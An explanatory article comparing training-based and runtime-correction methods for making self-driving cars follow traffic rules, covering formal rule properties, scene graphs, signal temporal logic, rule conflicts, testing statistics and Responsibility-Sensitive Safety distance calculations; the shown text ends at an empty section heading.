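# Training self-driving cars to obey traffic rules and correcting them while they drive

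## The two ways to make a driving system follow rules

A self-driving system is the set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car on its own. It has to obey the same traffic rules as a human driver, such as stopping at red lights, giving way and keeping its distance. Much of the software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on examples of driving instead of programming line by line. Rules such as stopping at red lights are not written into the network's code, so it follows them only as far as it happened to learn them in training.

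Engineers can make a driving system follow traffic rules in two ways. *Training for compliance* changes how the system's network learns, so that it breaks rules less often. *Runtime correction* leaves the network as it is and adds a separate component, the *corrector*, which checks each decision while the car drives and changes those that would break a rule. Each change is called an *intervention*.

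### Modular and end-to-end systems

For about two decades, most engineers built modular systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Perception software finds and classifies the objects around the car, prediction software forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, a planner computes a path, and a controller turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Each part passes a result that an engineer can read to the next.

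The planner produces a planned trajectory, which is a list of future positions with a speed for each. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example. The ego vehicle (the car that the system controls) starts 44 metres from a stop line at about 7 metres per second. The plan slows it to 5.09 metres per second after six seconds and 3.89 after eight. The traffic light is forecast to be yellow from two seconds and red at eight seconds, when the plan puts the car 0.75 metres past the line and still moving. Software that can read the trajectory can find this problem well before the car reaches the junction.

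An end-to-end system may have no such list. One network, or several trained together, maps sensor data to a path or directly to commands. During training, software compares the network's output with the desired one, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and works backwards through the whole network to find how each weight should change to reduce the loss. This works only if every part is differentiable, meaning that the software can calculate how a small change in the part's numbers changes its output. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe end-to-end learning as an increasingly dominant commercial strategy. They cite version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as a landmark because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in 2024.

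The label "end-to-end" is loose. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems described this way keep structured intermediate steps, and some keep safety filters. Two such systems appear often in research on rule compliance. TCP predicts both a trajectory and control commands. InterFuser uses a large network followed by a hand-written controller.

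### Writing a rule as a property

A traffic code is prose, and a computer needs a test with a yes-or-no answer. Researchers therefore rewrite a rule as a *property*, which has two parts. The *precondition* describes the situation in which the rule applies, and the *postcondition* sets the limit that it then puts on the vehicle's output. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* (2026), use six properties that refer to Virginia's driving code. One of them is: if the light for the ego lane is red or yellow, brake. Its postcondition requires an acceleration command between −1 and −0.25, on a scale where −1 is the hardest braking and 1 the strongest acceleration. With *x* for the situation and *y* for the output, a property has the form

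φ(x, y) = φ_X(x) ⇒ φ_Y(y)

where φ_X is the precondition and φ_Y the postcondition. If the light is green, the precondition is false, the property holds whatever the car does, and nothing needs checking.

An engineer, not the legislature, chose the number −0.25. The property is also a crude version of good driving, since it requires a car to brake on yellow even when it is about to cross the line.

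Some rules depend on more than a single instant. At a stop sign a car must stop and then go, so the right command depends on whether it has already stopped. *T4PC* (2025), a paper by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues on training for compliance, approximates this rule with two properties based on the car's speed: a moving car near the sign must brake, and a stationary one with a clear road ahead must accelerate. Sun and colleagues instead use a logic that can express time. Their version of China's red-light rule applies to a car that is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction and not turning right, and it requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds. Such a formula can also be used to calculate a planned trajectory's *robustness*, a number that measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule, with zero or below meaning that the plan breaks it.

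Properties must not contradict one another either, because no command can satisfy two that conflict. In the Virginia set, "accelerate at a green light" applies only if nothing is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, because another property requires braking when something is.

### Scene graphs

Checking a postcondition takes one comparison between numbers. Checking a precondition is harder, because a camera produces pixels and the rule is about "the light for the ego lane". Object detectors partly solve this by drawing boxes around cars and traffic lights. Toledo (2025) compares the options in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, and finds that even three-dimensional boxes leave out attributes, such as the colour of a light, and relations, such as which lane the light controls. At a junction with several lights, both determine whether the car must stop.

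A *scene graph* records both. It describes a traffic scene as objects and the relations between them. Toledo's smallest example has three objects (the ego vehicle, its lane and a traffic light) and three facts:

- the ego vehicle *is in* the ego lane;
- the traffic light *controls the traffic of* the ego lane;
- the traffic light *is* red.

To test the precondition, a program starts at the ego vehicle, follows the link to its lane, finds the light that controls that lane, and reads the colour. Another car would add an object, with relations such as "in front of" and "within 10 metres".

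The reliability of this check depends on where the scene graph comes from. In a simulator, software can copy the graph from the simulator's own data without error, which gives a *simulator-truth* scene graph. A car on a real road has no such data, so it must infer a *camera-based* scene graph from images. If it misses a distant traffic light, the rule's precondition is evaluated as false and the check skips the rule without warning.

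### Where a rule can act

The red-light property can enter a driving system at four points, two of them before the car ever drives.

A method can apply the rules to the training data. If the examples include a driver who accelerated at a red light, a network that learns by imitation will learn to do the same. In T4PC, Toledo and colleagues check every recorded frame against every rule and switch off the ordinary loss on frames where the recorded action breaks a rule. They also check that enough frames satisfy each rule's precondition, since a network cannot learn to brake for red lights if its data contain very few of them.

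One way to make a driving system follow rules is to change the loss used in training. For a frame with a red light, the training software adds a penalty, the *property loss*, equal to the distance between the network's command and the permitted range. The upper limit of that range is −0.25, so a command of 0.6 has a property loss of 0.85. A command of −0.5 is inside the range, so its property loss is zero.

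While the car is driving, a rule can be used to correct its planned trajectory. REDriver, a corrector by Sun and colleagues, runs between the modules of the driving system. It checks the plan and changes it if a violation looks likely, weighing the gain in compliance against the size of the change. Engineers can also write rules into the planner itself. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys planners that treat a minimum following distance as a hard constraint, or that remove overtaking from the options in a no-passing zone. Writing rules into the planner is neither training nor correction, so the division into two ways fits best for systems that learn to drive.

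Last, the property can act on the final control command. M4PC, the corrector in Toledo and colleagues' 2026 paper, takes the command the system is about to issue and, if it falls outside the permitted range, moves it to the nearest permitted value. A command of 0.6 at a red light becomes −0.25. The distance between the two values is the same 0.85 that served as a penalty in training, and Toledo and colleagues say that the training method inspired the corrector. Training uses that distance to adjust millions of weights, which should improve later commands, while the corrector changes only the current command.

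### Testing, monitoring and enforcement

The M4PC paper, by Toledo and colleagues, calls techniques that make a driving system comply with rules "enforcement" and divides them into two classes: those that build compliance in during development and training, such as T4PC, and those that enforce it at runtime, such as REDriver. Research on rule compliance also includes testing and monitoring, which detect violations but don't change what the car does. Testing runs the system through many scenarios during development. It can find a great many violations, but Toledo and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee or even estimate how well the system complies in general. After release, monitoring detects the violations that testing missed.

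They call the training class compliance "by construction". The phrase can mislead, because in this debate it means only that the network was trained towards compliance. Toledo likewise writes that a modified loss yields components that "exhibit safe behaviors by construction", but concedes in the same dissertation that such training does not guarantee that the system will not fail in operation.

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, "correct by construction" has a much stronger meaning: the way a component is derived from its specification proves that the component meets it. In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) apply the term to correctors. Their standard example is a *shield*, which an algorithm computes from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The algorithm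 treats driving, or any other task, as a game against the environment and keeps every action that cannot lead to a violation, however long the game goes on. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the system chooses, and a post-shield overwrites an unsafe action after the choice. The proof holds only if the model captures everything about the environment that matters for safety. The survey lists better data and better training separately, among methods that cannot give strict guarantees.

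One literature therefore uses these words for the class of methods without a guarantee, while the other uses them for a corrector with a proof. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) use them for something in between. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, they train a network with a loss that encodes logical constraints, run a verification program on it, and train again. Any guarantee comes from the verification program. Toledo and colleagues note in T4PC that verification becomes harder as networks get larger, which is one reason to settle for training without it.

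### What each class needs

Training for compliance requires the network's weights, its training data and a way to send the loss backwards through the system. The loss cannot pass through hand-written code, so T4PC's developers had to build a neural network that approximated InterFuser's coded controller before they could apply T4PC to InterFuser. The method cannot be used on a modular system with many hand-written parts, or on any system whose maker will not share the weights. Its advantage is that the finished car needs nothing extra, because the scene graphs and the property loss are used only during training.

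A corrector has to run in the car and monitor the road whenever the car is driving. REDriver can treat the planner and the controller as black boxes, but it needs a plan that it can read and change, and a description of the surroundings in a known format. Apollo and Autoware, two widely used open-source modular systems, provide both, but a network that maps images directly to pedal commands does not. This limitation matters more as the industry moves to end-to-end designs. Sun and colleagues also assume that the sensor data reaching the system are accurate.

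M4PC requires the least from the driving system. It needs only the raw sensor inputs and the final control outputs, so it works with both architectures. But the corrector must include a second perception system to build the scene graph, and that system makes errors of its own.

### The claim that the two are complementary

Toledo and colleagues write in the introduction to the M4PC paper that the two classes of technique are complementary. Building compliance into training, they write, is "always beneficial as it reduces the need for applying corrections at runtime". Because training does not produce perfect behaviour, runtime correction adds a layer of assurance in the field.

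Much of this follows almost directly from how the two methods work. A corrector intervenes when a precondition holds and the command lies outside the permitted range. Training for compliance pulls commands into that range, so if both methods use the same properties, the corrector should have fewer commands to change. The word "always" makes the claim stronger, because it requires that what the network learned carries over to new roads and that retraining doesn't worsen some other part of its driving.

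Reducing interventions is useful because they have drawbacks. *FixDrive* (2025), which presents a method for repairing driving behaviour, argues in its abstract that correcting trajectories at runtime lacks transparency and "should be a measure of last resort". Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that M4PC also corrects for its listed properties even when this violates unlisted ones. For example, a corrector with only a red-light property will brake without accounting for a lorry close behind.

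Other researchers describe the relation similarly. Manas and colleagues, for instance, call runtime monitoring a reactive layer that complements rule filtering in the planner. But this agreement among engineers is about what should work. The M4PC paper compares training and correction on the same driving systems but leaves measuring them together to future work.

### CARLA and its driving score

Most of the experiments relevant to the claim take place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that models towns, weather and traffic. Its public leaderboard tests driving systems on set routes and counts their infractions. The main metric, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each violation. The penalty formula changed between CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and its *Evaluation Criteria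 for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

| Infraction | Multiplier in version 1.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Version 1.0 multiplies the penalties together. A system that finishes its route but runs one red light and one stop sign scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 56, while one that drives 60 percent of the route cleanly and then parks scores 60. Contestants noticed that stopping early could raise their scores, and in March 2025 CARLA changed the formula to prevent this. Version 2.1 divides the percentage of the route completed by 1 plus the sum of the penalty coefficients, so the full route with the same two infractions scores 100 ÷ 1.65, or about 60.6, slightly more than stopping at 60 percent.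 CARLA advises against comparing scores from version 2.1 with those from version 2.0.

A car can avoid running red lights by not moving, which complicates research on compliance. *GraphPilot* (2025) adds scene graphs to the training of language-based driving systems. In one of its experiments, the version with the best infraction score completed only 48 percent of its routes on average and ran out of time most often. Another version completed 56 percent but committed more infractions. The first version scored better partly because it met less traffic, so infractions and route completion have to be considered together.

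The driving score also doesn't include how often the corrector intervenes. Two cars can both score 80 even if the corrector acts twice on a route in one and two hundred times in the other. To find out whether training leaves less to correct, researchers have to count the interventions separately.

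## Studies of traffic law: how much of it can be turned into checkable rules

An intervention count is useful only if the rules are complete and correct. If no rule covers giving way to ambulances, a car that blocks one adds nothing to the property loss in training, and the corrector does not change its commands on the road. If a rule is wrong, training teaches the network the wrong behaviour and the corrector enforces it. Combining the two methods does not protect against missing or wrong rules when both use the same list of properties, as they do in Toledo's dissertation. In simulation, some corrected cars still collided in situations that their rules did not cover. Both methods therefore depend on how much of a traffic code can be turned into checkable rules.

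### The Virginia count

Toledo reports that a formal language can express 76 percent of the Virginia driving rules that apply to self-driving cars. The figure comes from *Scene Flow Specifications*, in which Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) used their own judgement to sort the 207 numbered sections of one chapter of the state's code, "Regulation of Traffic". They kept 114 sections and set aside 93 that deal with administration or make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the ban on driving for more than thirteen hours in any twenty-four.

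| Can the language express the section? | Sections | Share of the 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | 87 | 76% |
| Only some of its clauses | 8 | 7% |
| No, because the rule requires tracking a particular vehicle | 15 | 13% |
| No, because the wording is too vague | 4 | 4% |

The language combines questions about scene graphs with statements about the order of events. A section counts as "expressible" if the language could state it, assuming that the scene graph supplies the facts, even if no one has written the formula. Toledo wrote out nine formulas, but six come from sections that the same dissertation lists as partly expressible or not expressible, so those six are approximations.

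Whether a section counts as vague or expressible is also a matter of judgement. One of the four vague sections bans reckless driving, which the code defines as driving so as to endanger life, limb or property. Another section, which bans following a vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", is hardly more exact, but *Scene Flow Specifications* treats it as a tracking problem and assumes that the software building the scene graph already has a definition of "too close". This moves the vagueness from the rule into the definition of a relation in the scene graph.

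The percentage is also a poor measure of danger, because every section counts once, whatever it governs. Five of the twelve sections on right of way cannot be expressed in the language, and a car that obeyed all 87 expressible sections could still pull out in front of someone. The study measures how much of the text a set of rules could cover, but reading the traffic code cannot show whether a car with those rules would be safe.

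Most other attempts cover less of a traffic code, though some treat their rules in more depth. Manas and colleagues describe formal versions of motorway and junction rules based on German law and the Vienna Convention, and a version of the safe-distance rule checked in a proof assistant. They also describe a method for breaking legal text down into logic that legal experts can check. They note that formalizing a whole code is arduous, so researchers often start with a subset. New rule languages are still appearing, such as the one in *MakSafe* (2026), which also locates the sequence of actions behind a violation.

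### A red light in signal temporal logic

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote formulas for 24 Chinese traffic laws and used them to test Apollo, the driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. REDriver, the corrector described earlier, uses the same formula language.

Article 38(3) of the regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but lets a vehicle turn right if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. For a car that is not turning right, the formula is:

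□( (light = red ∧ (D(stop line) < 2 ∨ D(junction) < 2) ∧ ¬(direction = right)) → ◇[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )

The notation is *signal temporal logic*, a logic for quantities that change over time. Its smallest parts are comparisons, such as speed < 0.5, which are true or false at each moment. D is the distance ahead in metres. The operators combine the comparisons:

- ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".
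- → means "if … then". The precondition is on its left and the postcondition on its right.
- ◇[0,3] means "eventually": what follows must become true at some point in the next three seconds.
- □ means "always": the whole statement must hold at every moment of the drive.

The language needs only one basic time operator, U, for "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ is true if ψ becomes true between *a* and *b* seconds from now and φ holds up to that point. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ".

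The planned trajectory from the previous section, in which the car runs a light that is about to turn red, shows how the check works. At six seconds the car is 8.15 metres from the line and the light is yellow, so the precondition is false and the plan passes at that point. At eight seconds the light is red and the distance is −0.75 metres, which is less than 2, so the precondition is true. The car is moving at 3.89 metres per second and the plan has no later point at which it is slower, so the formula is false and the plan breaks the rule.

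A car can still satisfy the formula while breaking the law. Suppose it reaches the two-metre zone at 5 metres per second with the light already red, and brakes evenly to a halt over 2.8 seconds. It travels 7 metres and stops 5 metres past the line, inside the junction. This satisfies the formula, because the car's speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds, but the article prohibits it.

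The second half of the formula is stricter than the law, which permits a right turn on red but doesn't require it. Under the formula, if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres, the car's speed must exceed 0.5 within two seconds. A cautious driver who waits for green breaks this rule, and so does a driver stuck behind a queue that has no priority. The reason for requiring movement is that a rule that only demanded stopping would miss hesitation. In one of the LawBreaker tests, Apollo had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed the junction on red.

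Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws in these tests, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents. Writing the laws down as checkable rules let the testers search for violations, whereas earlier testing tools had mostly checked whether the car reached its destination without a collision.

### The numbers that the law leaves out

The regulations do not state how soon a car must start moving or stop. Sun and colleagues point out that most traffic laws are ambiguous in this way and rely on common sense, which a program does not have. They chose numbers and let users change them, and Toledo had to do the same for Virginia.

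| Rule | What the law leaves open | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, China | How near the line the rule begins | 2 metres |
| Red light, China | How soon the car must stop | 3 seconds |
| Red light, China | What counts as stopped | Below 0.5 metres per second |
| Fog lights, China | How thick fog must be | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Following distance, Virginia | How close is unreasonable | 4, 7 or 10 metres, depending on the property |
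| Stop sign, Virginia | What counts as stopped | Below 0.1 metres per second |

Toledo used 4 and 7 metres in the monitoring rules because earlier scene-graph software already had relations for those distances, called "near collision" and "super near". A car travelling 8 metres behind another at 100 kilometres an hour breaks neither rule, although it would cover that gap in 0.3 seconds. *Scene Flow Specifications* suggests that a better relation could adjust for speed and road conditions.

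The formulas in LawBreaker and REDriver both use 0.5 as the speed threshold for "stopped", but LawBreaker's list of variables gives speed in kilometres per hour, while the later list by Sun and colleagues for REDriver gives it in metres per second. If the units are as printed, the threshold in REDriver, the corrector, is 3.6 times the one in LawBreaker, the testing tool. The difference may be harmless at a red light, but it shows how easily a rule's meaning can change while its formula looks the same.

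### Rules that need a memory

At a stop sign, the right command depends on whether the car has already stopped, which a single frame cannot show.

Toledo's monitoring rule for stop signs solves this with a logic that works on a sequence of frames:

G( (¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X( hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop) ) )

G means "always", like □, and X means "in the next frame". The left side picks out the moment when a stop sign first controls the car's lane. From then on, the sign must keep controlling the lane until the car has stopped or the recording ends. The car therefore may not pass the sign without having stopped. Software turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that it moves between as frames arrive. Its current state serves as the memory.

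Even this rule is weaker than the law, as Toledo says. It allows a stop well short of the line and does not require a separate stop at each of two successive signs. *STADA* (2026), which generates tests from such specifications, describes a fuller sequence of stopping, waiting, and proceeding when the way is clear.

Neither the training method nor the corrector in Toledo's dissertation can use the formula with its memory. The training software computes the loss from one frame at a time, and it has no way to trace a violation that unfolds over fifty frames back to one particular command. The corrector needs a fixed range of allowed commands, and the formula does not supply one. Toledo therefore falls back on the two speed-based properties mentioned earlier, each of which looks at a single moment. They divide at 0.1 metres per second, the value at which CARLA's own low-level controller treats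 a car as stationary:

- If the car is moving at 0.1 metres per second or more and a stop sign within 10 metres applies to it, the acceleration command must be −1, which is full braking.
- If the car is slower than that, the same sign applies, and nothing is within 7 metres ahead in its lane, the command must be at least 0.75.

The two properties use the car's current speed as a poor substitute for remembering whether it has already stopped. Once the car pulls away and passes 0.1 metres per second, the first property applies again and requires full braking. A car that followed both properties exactly would move towards the junction in tiny jerks, unless the scene graph stopped linking the sign to its lane.

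The 76 percent figure is a poor guide to what the training method or the corrector can enforce, because it applies to a language with time operators, built for monitoring. The two methods accept only properties of a single moment, and only those whose postcondition is one continuous range for each command. They cannot accept a rule such as "steer hard left or hard right to avoid the obstacle", because it allows two separate ranges. Toledo does not count how many of the 114 sections meet these limits. REDriver is better suited to rules that span time, since it checks a plan covering the next several seconds.

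Checking some rules requires remembering which vehicle did what. For the ban on following too closely, a checker must track whether a car stays too close behind the same vehicle. If it only checks whether the car is too close to any vehicle in two consecutive frames, it will wrongly flag a driver who is briefly close behind a van, changes lane, and is then close behind a different car. At a junction with stop signs, the checker must remember which car arrived first, because the second must wait for it.

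Woodlief and colleagues added variables that stay attached to one vehicle from frame to frame. The monitor runs a copy of the automaton for each vehicle that the variable could refer to, and reports a violation only if a single copy reaches one. With this addition, their language covers 110 of the 114 sections (96 percent), all but the four vague ones. In 30 simulated drives with three research driving systems, the monitor detected more than 40 violations of the newly covered rules, 34 of them failures to yield at intersections. The addition makes perception harder, because the scene graph must identify the same car in every frame and keep track of it when a lorry hides it.

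### Rules that conflict

Toledo's training method checks for contradictory properties before training starts. For each pair of properties, the software looks for a recorded frame in which both preconditions hold. If it finds one, a solver tests whether any command satisfies both postconditions. The developer must rewrite any pair that fails. Checking pairs is enough because if every two ranges overlap, all of them share at least one value. The whole check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

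But the check covers only situations that occur in the data. Toledo argues that this is no problem for training, which uses the same data. However, the corrector relies on the same check and must also work in new situations on the road. Two of the properties, as printed in the dissertation, conflict. One requires braking when anything is within 10 metres ahead in the lane. The other, a stop-sign property, requires a stationary car to accelerate if nothing is within 7 metres. If another car is 8 metres ahead, as in a loosely spaced queue, both apply, and the command would have to be both below −0.25 and above 0.75. Both properties are in the set that Toledo used to correct Pylot, one of the three test systems.

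A developer could fix this pair by changing a 7 to a 10. Other conflicts come from the road situation itself, and to handle them some planners rank the rules and break the least important first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks highest, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The planner gives each possible path a penalty for each rule, where 0 means no violation.

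| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane and gets almost nowhere | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner compares paths by their cost on the highest-ranked rule first, and looks at a lower-ranked rule only when the paths tie on every rule above it. Exact costs rarely tie, so a path that costs 3.005 on the top rule would beat one that costs 3.006 even if it did much worse on every other rule. To avoid this, the planner first sorts the costs into a few bands and treats costs in the same band as equal.

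Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object that a fixed ranking cannot adapt to the situation. Their planner divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable, then finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable rules that makes some path possible. Next, it considers slightly larger violations and compares the risk to each person and vehicle involved. In one simulated scenario, an out-of-control vehicle heads toward a car waiting at a red light. With the smallest violation, the car moves slightly into the emergency lane but remains in danger. The second step moves the car further into the lane, so it gets out of the way sooner.

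That is a good argument against simply minimising rule-breaking, though it rests on two simulated scenarios. It also makes it very important which rules are negotiable. In both scenarios the car must stay on the drivable surface, but every other rule is negotiable, including keeping a safe distance from pedestrians and cyclists.

### Lawful exceptions

Crossing a line to pass a broken-down vehicle may be legal. Manas and colleagues describe crossing a line to avoid an obstacle as choosing the "lesser evil", and Halder and colleagues count it as a breach of a low-ranked rule. Where the law allows the crossing, a faithful formula would put the exception in the precondition, as the formula for Article 38(3) does with right turns. This matters because Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve any deliberate violation before the car carries it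 out, and it would be strange to require that approval for a legal manoeuvre.

The exception is hard to write down because "stay out of the opposite lane unless your own is blocked" needs a definition of "blocked", and in a single frame a broken-down car looks much like one waiting at a light. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every such combination in advance, so they have the planner resolve conflicts as they arise.

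Toledo's properties have no exceptions and are not ranked. One property used in training forbids a car in the leftmost lane from steering left outside a junction. Suppose a careful driver in a recording breaks this property by steering left out of that lane to get round a stranded lorry. The training software would switch off the ordinary loss for those frames and penalise the network for steering left, and a corrector given the same property would steer the car back towards the lorry.

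## Theory: what each approach can guarantee, and what two layers add

Even if an engineer has removed the contradictions, added the missing exceptions and ended up with exactly the right list of properties, neither training nor runtime correction would make a car obey the list in all circumstances. Training can only provide evidence about how often a network breaks a rule. Runtime correction can come with a proof that the car won't break the rule, but the proof applies only while its assumptions hold.

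### Why a low training loss is not a guarantee

The property loss is an average over recorded frames. If it falls to zero, the network's command was in the permitted range on every one of those frames. The network's behaviour on any other image depends on its weights, and many different sets of weights fit the same recordings equally well. A network with zero loss could still accelerate at a red light half hidden by a lorry if no recorded frame showed such a light.

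In practice, networks do generalise to new images, since otherwise they couldn't be trained to drive. But Könighofer and colleagues point out that there is no automated way to check whether a network generalises well enough to avoid unsafe outputs.

Driving makes this harder because the network's own commands determine what it sees next. If it brakes slightly late, it is soon closer to the line and moving faster than any of the careful drivers in its training data, so the data has no example of what to do from there. Other drivers also react to the car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua conclude in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that recordings alone cannot validate driving decisions, because they show how people reacted to a different driver.

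### What 10,000 clean encounters can show

Engineers can instead test the trained network in new situations and count its violations. Suppose a car meets 10,000 red lights and stops at every one. If its true chance of running a red light is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. To find the highest *p* that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this to 5 percent:

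(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

A network that runs 3 red lights in 10,000 would therefore pass this test one time in twenty. At that rate, a car that meets 50 red lights a day would run one about every two months, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would run 15 a day.

Even this limit holds only if the test encounters are independent and resemble those the car will meet on the road. If the 10,000 red lights come from 100 visits to each of 100 junctions, and a junction's layout determines whether the network detects the light, the test contains only 100 independent results and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. A test in dry daylight gives no limit for driving in snow.

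For fatal accidents, the required test distance becomes impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. They prove that a system with exactly this rate has at least a 13 percent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length would not distinguish it from a system that never has a fatal accident. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. The 95 percent standard used above would triple that. Any change to the driving software, including retraining a network to comply with rules, restarts the count because it may introduce a new kind of failure.

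Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but someone has to show that the simulator matches reality. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly, and then a new program that very occasionally does something odd, confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old program never caused any. This is a serious objection to using a simulator to certify the rate of extremely rare events, but it has less force against an experiment in which violations fall from dozens to a handful, since a rough simulator may be good enough to show a difference of that size.

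### Simplex: a backup controller and the moment to switch

With runtime correction, engineers don't need statistical evidence that the network is safe if they can trust a component that overrules it. The classic design, the *Simplex architecture*, combines a complex controller that drives well but can't be verified, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and logic that switches between them. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the pupil may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

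One safety controller was built for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Many times a second, software computes every position the car could reach within a short time. If any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted positions of another car, the safety controller takes over.

The hard part is switching early enough. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that looking ahead for a fixed time does not guarantee safety. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The switching logic looks one second ahead, so it detects the collision only when the lorry is 20 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second.

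When the lorry was 22 metres away, the car was still in the *safe set*, since it had not hit anything. But it had already left the *recoverable set*, which contains only states from which the safety controller can keep the car safe from then on. The system has to switch to the safety controller before the car leaves the recoverable set.

This shows a weakness in properties that depend only on a single moment. One of the Virginia properties requires braking when anything is within 10 metres ahead in the lane. Even if a corrector enforced it perfectly, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would still hit the lorry, because it would have left the recoverable set 15 metres before the property applied.

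Switching early also has drawbacks. Sometimes the network would have braked by itself a moment later, and Miller and colleagues show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can rule out safe uses of the complex controller. At the extreme, a car that always uses its safety controller is safe but gets no benefit from the network.

### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

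*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose in place of statistical testing, gives a formula for the edge of the recoverable set when one car follows another. RSS aims to ensure that the self-driving car never *causes* an accident. It does not try to prevent every accident, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from driving into it. The model expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, and the simplest is not to hit anyone from behind.

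The worst case for the rear car is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then takes some time to respond, and brakes more gently than the front car. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time, b_r is the least braking that it will then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

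For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 1 second and acceleration of 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels during the response time: 20 + 1 | 21 m |
| Rear car brakes from 22 m/s: 22² ÷ 8 | 60.5 m |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s: 20² ÷ 16 | −25 m |
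| Minimum gap | 56.5 m |

At this speed, 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds. The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², it shrinks to about 26 metres. If there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it grows to 81.5 metres, because the rear car must then treat every car ahead as standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the numbers.

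The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front is by induction over time. The cars cannot collide while the gap is at least d_min, so the gap must fall below d_min before any collision. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time and must then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The cars do not collide during this response because d_min allows for exactly this worst case. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies, and a car that has stopped may not set off until then.

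The rule also avoids the kind of conflict found among the Virginia properties, where one property required braking and another acceleration. It sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each car in view, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. But if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead.

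*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of a version of this argument, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof covers movement along the lane and carries over to Python code compiled from the model. Machine checking removes most of the doubt about the mathematics, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

### Fail-safe trajectories

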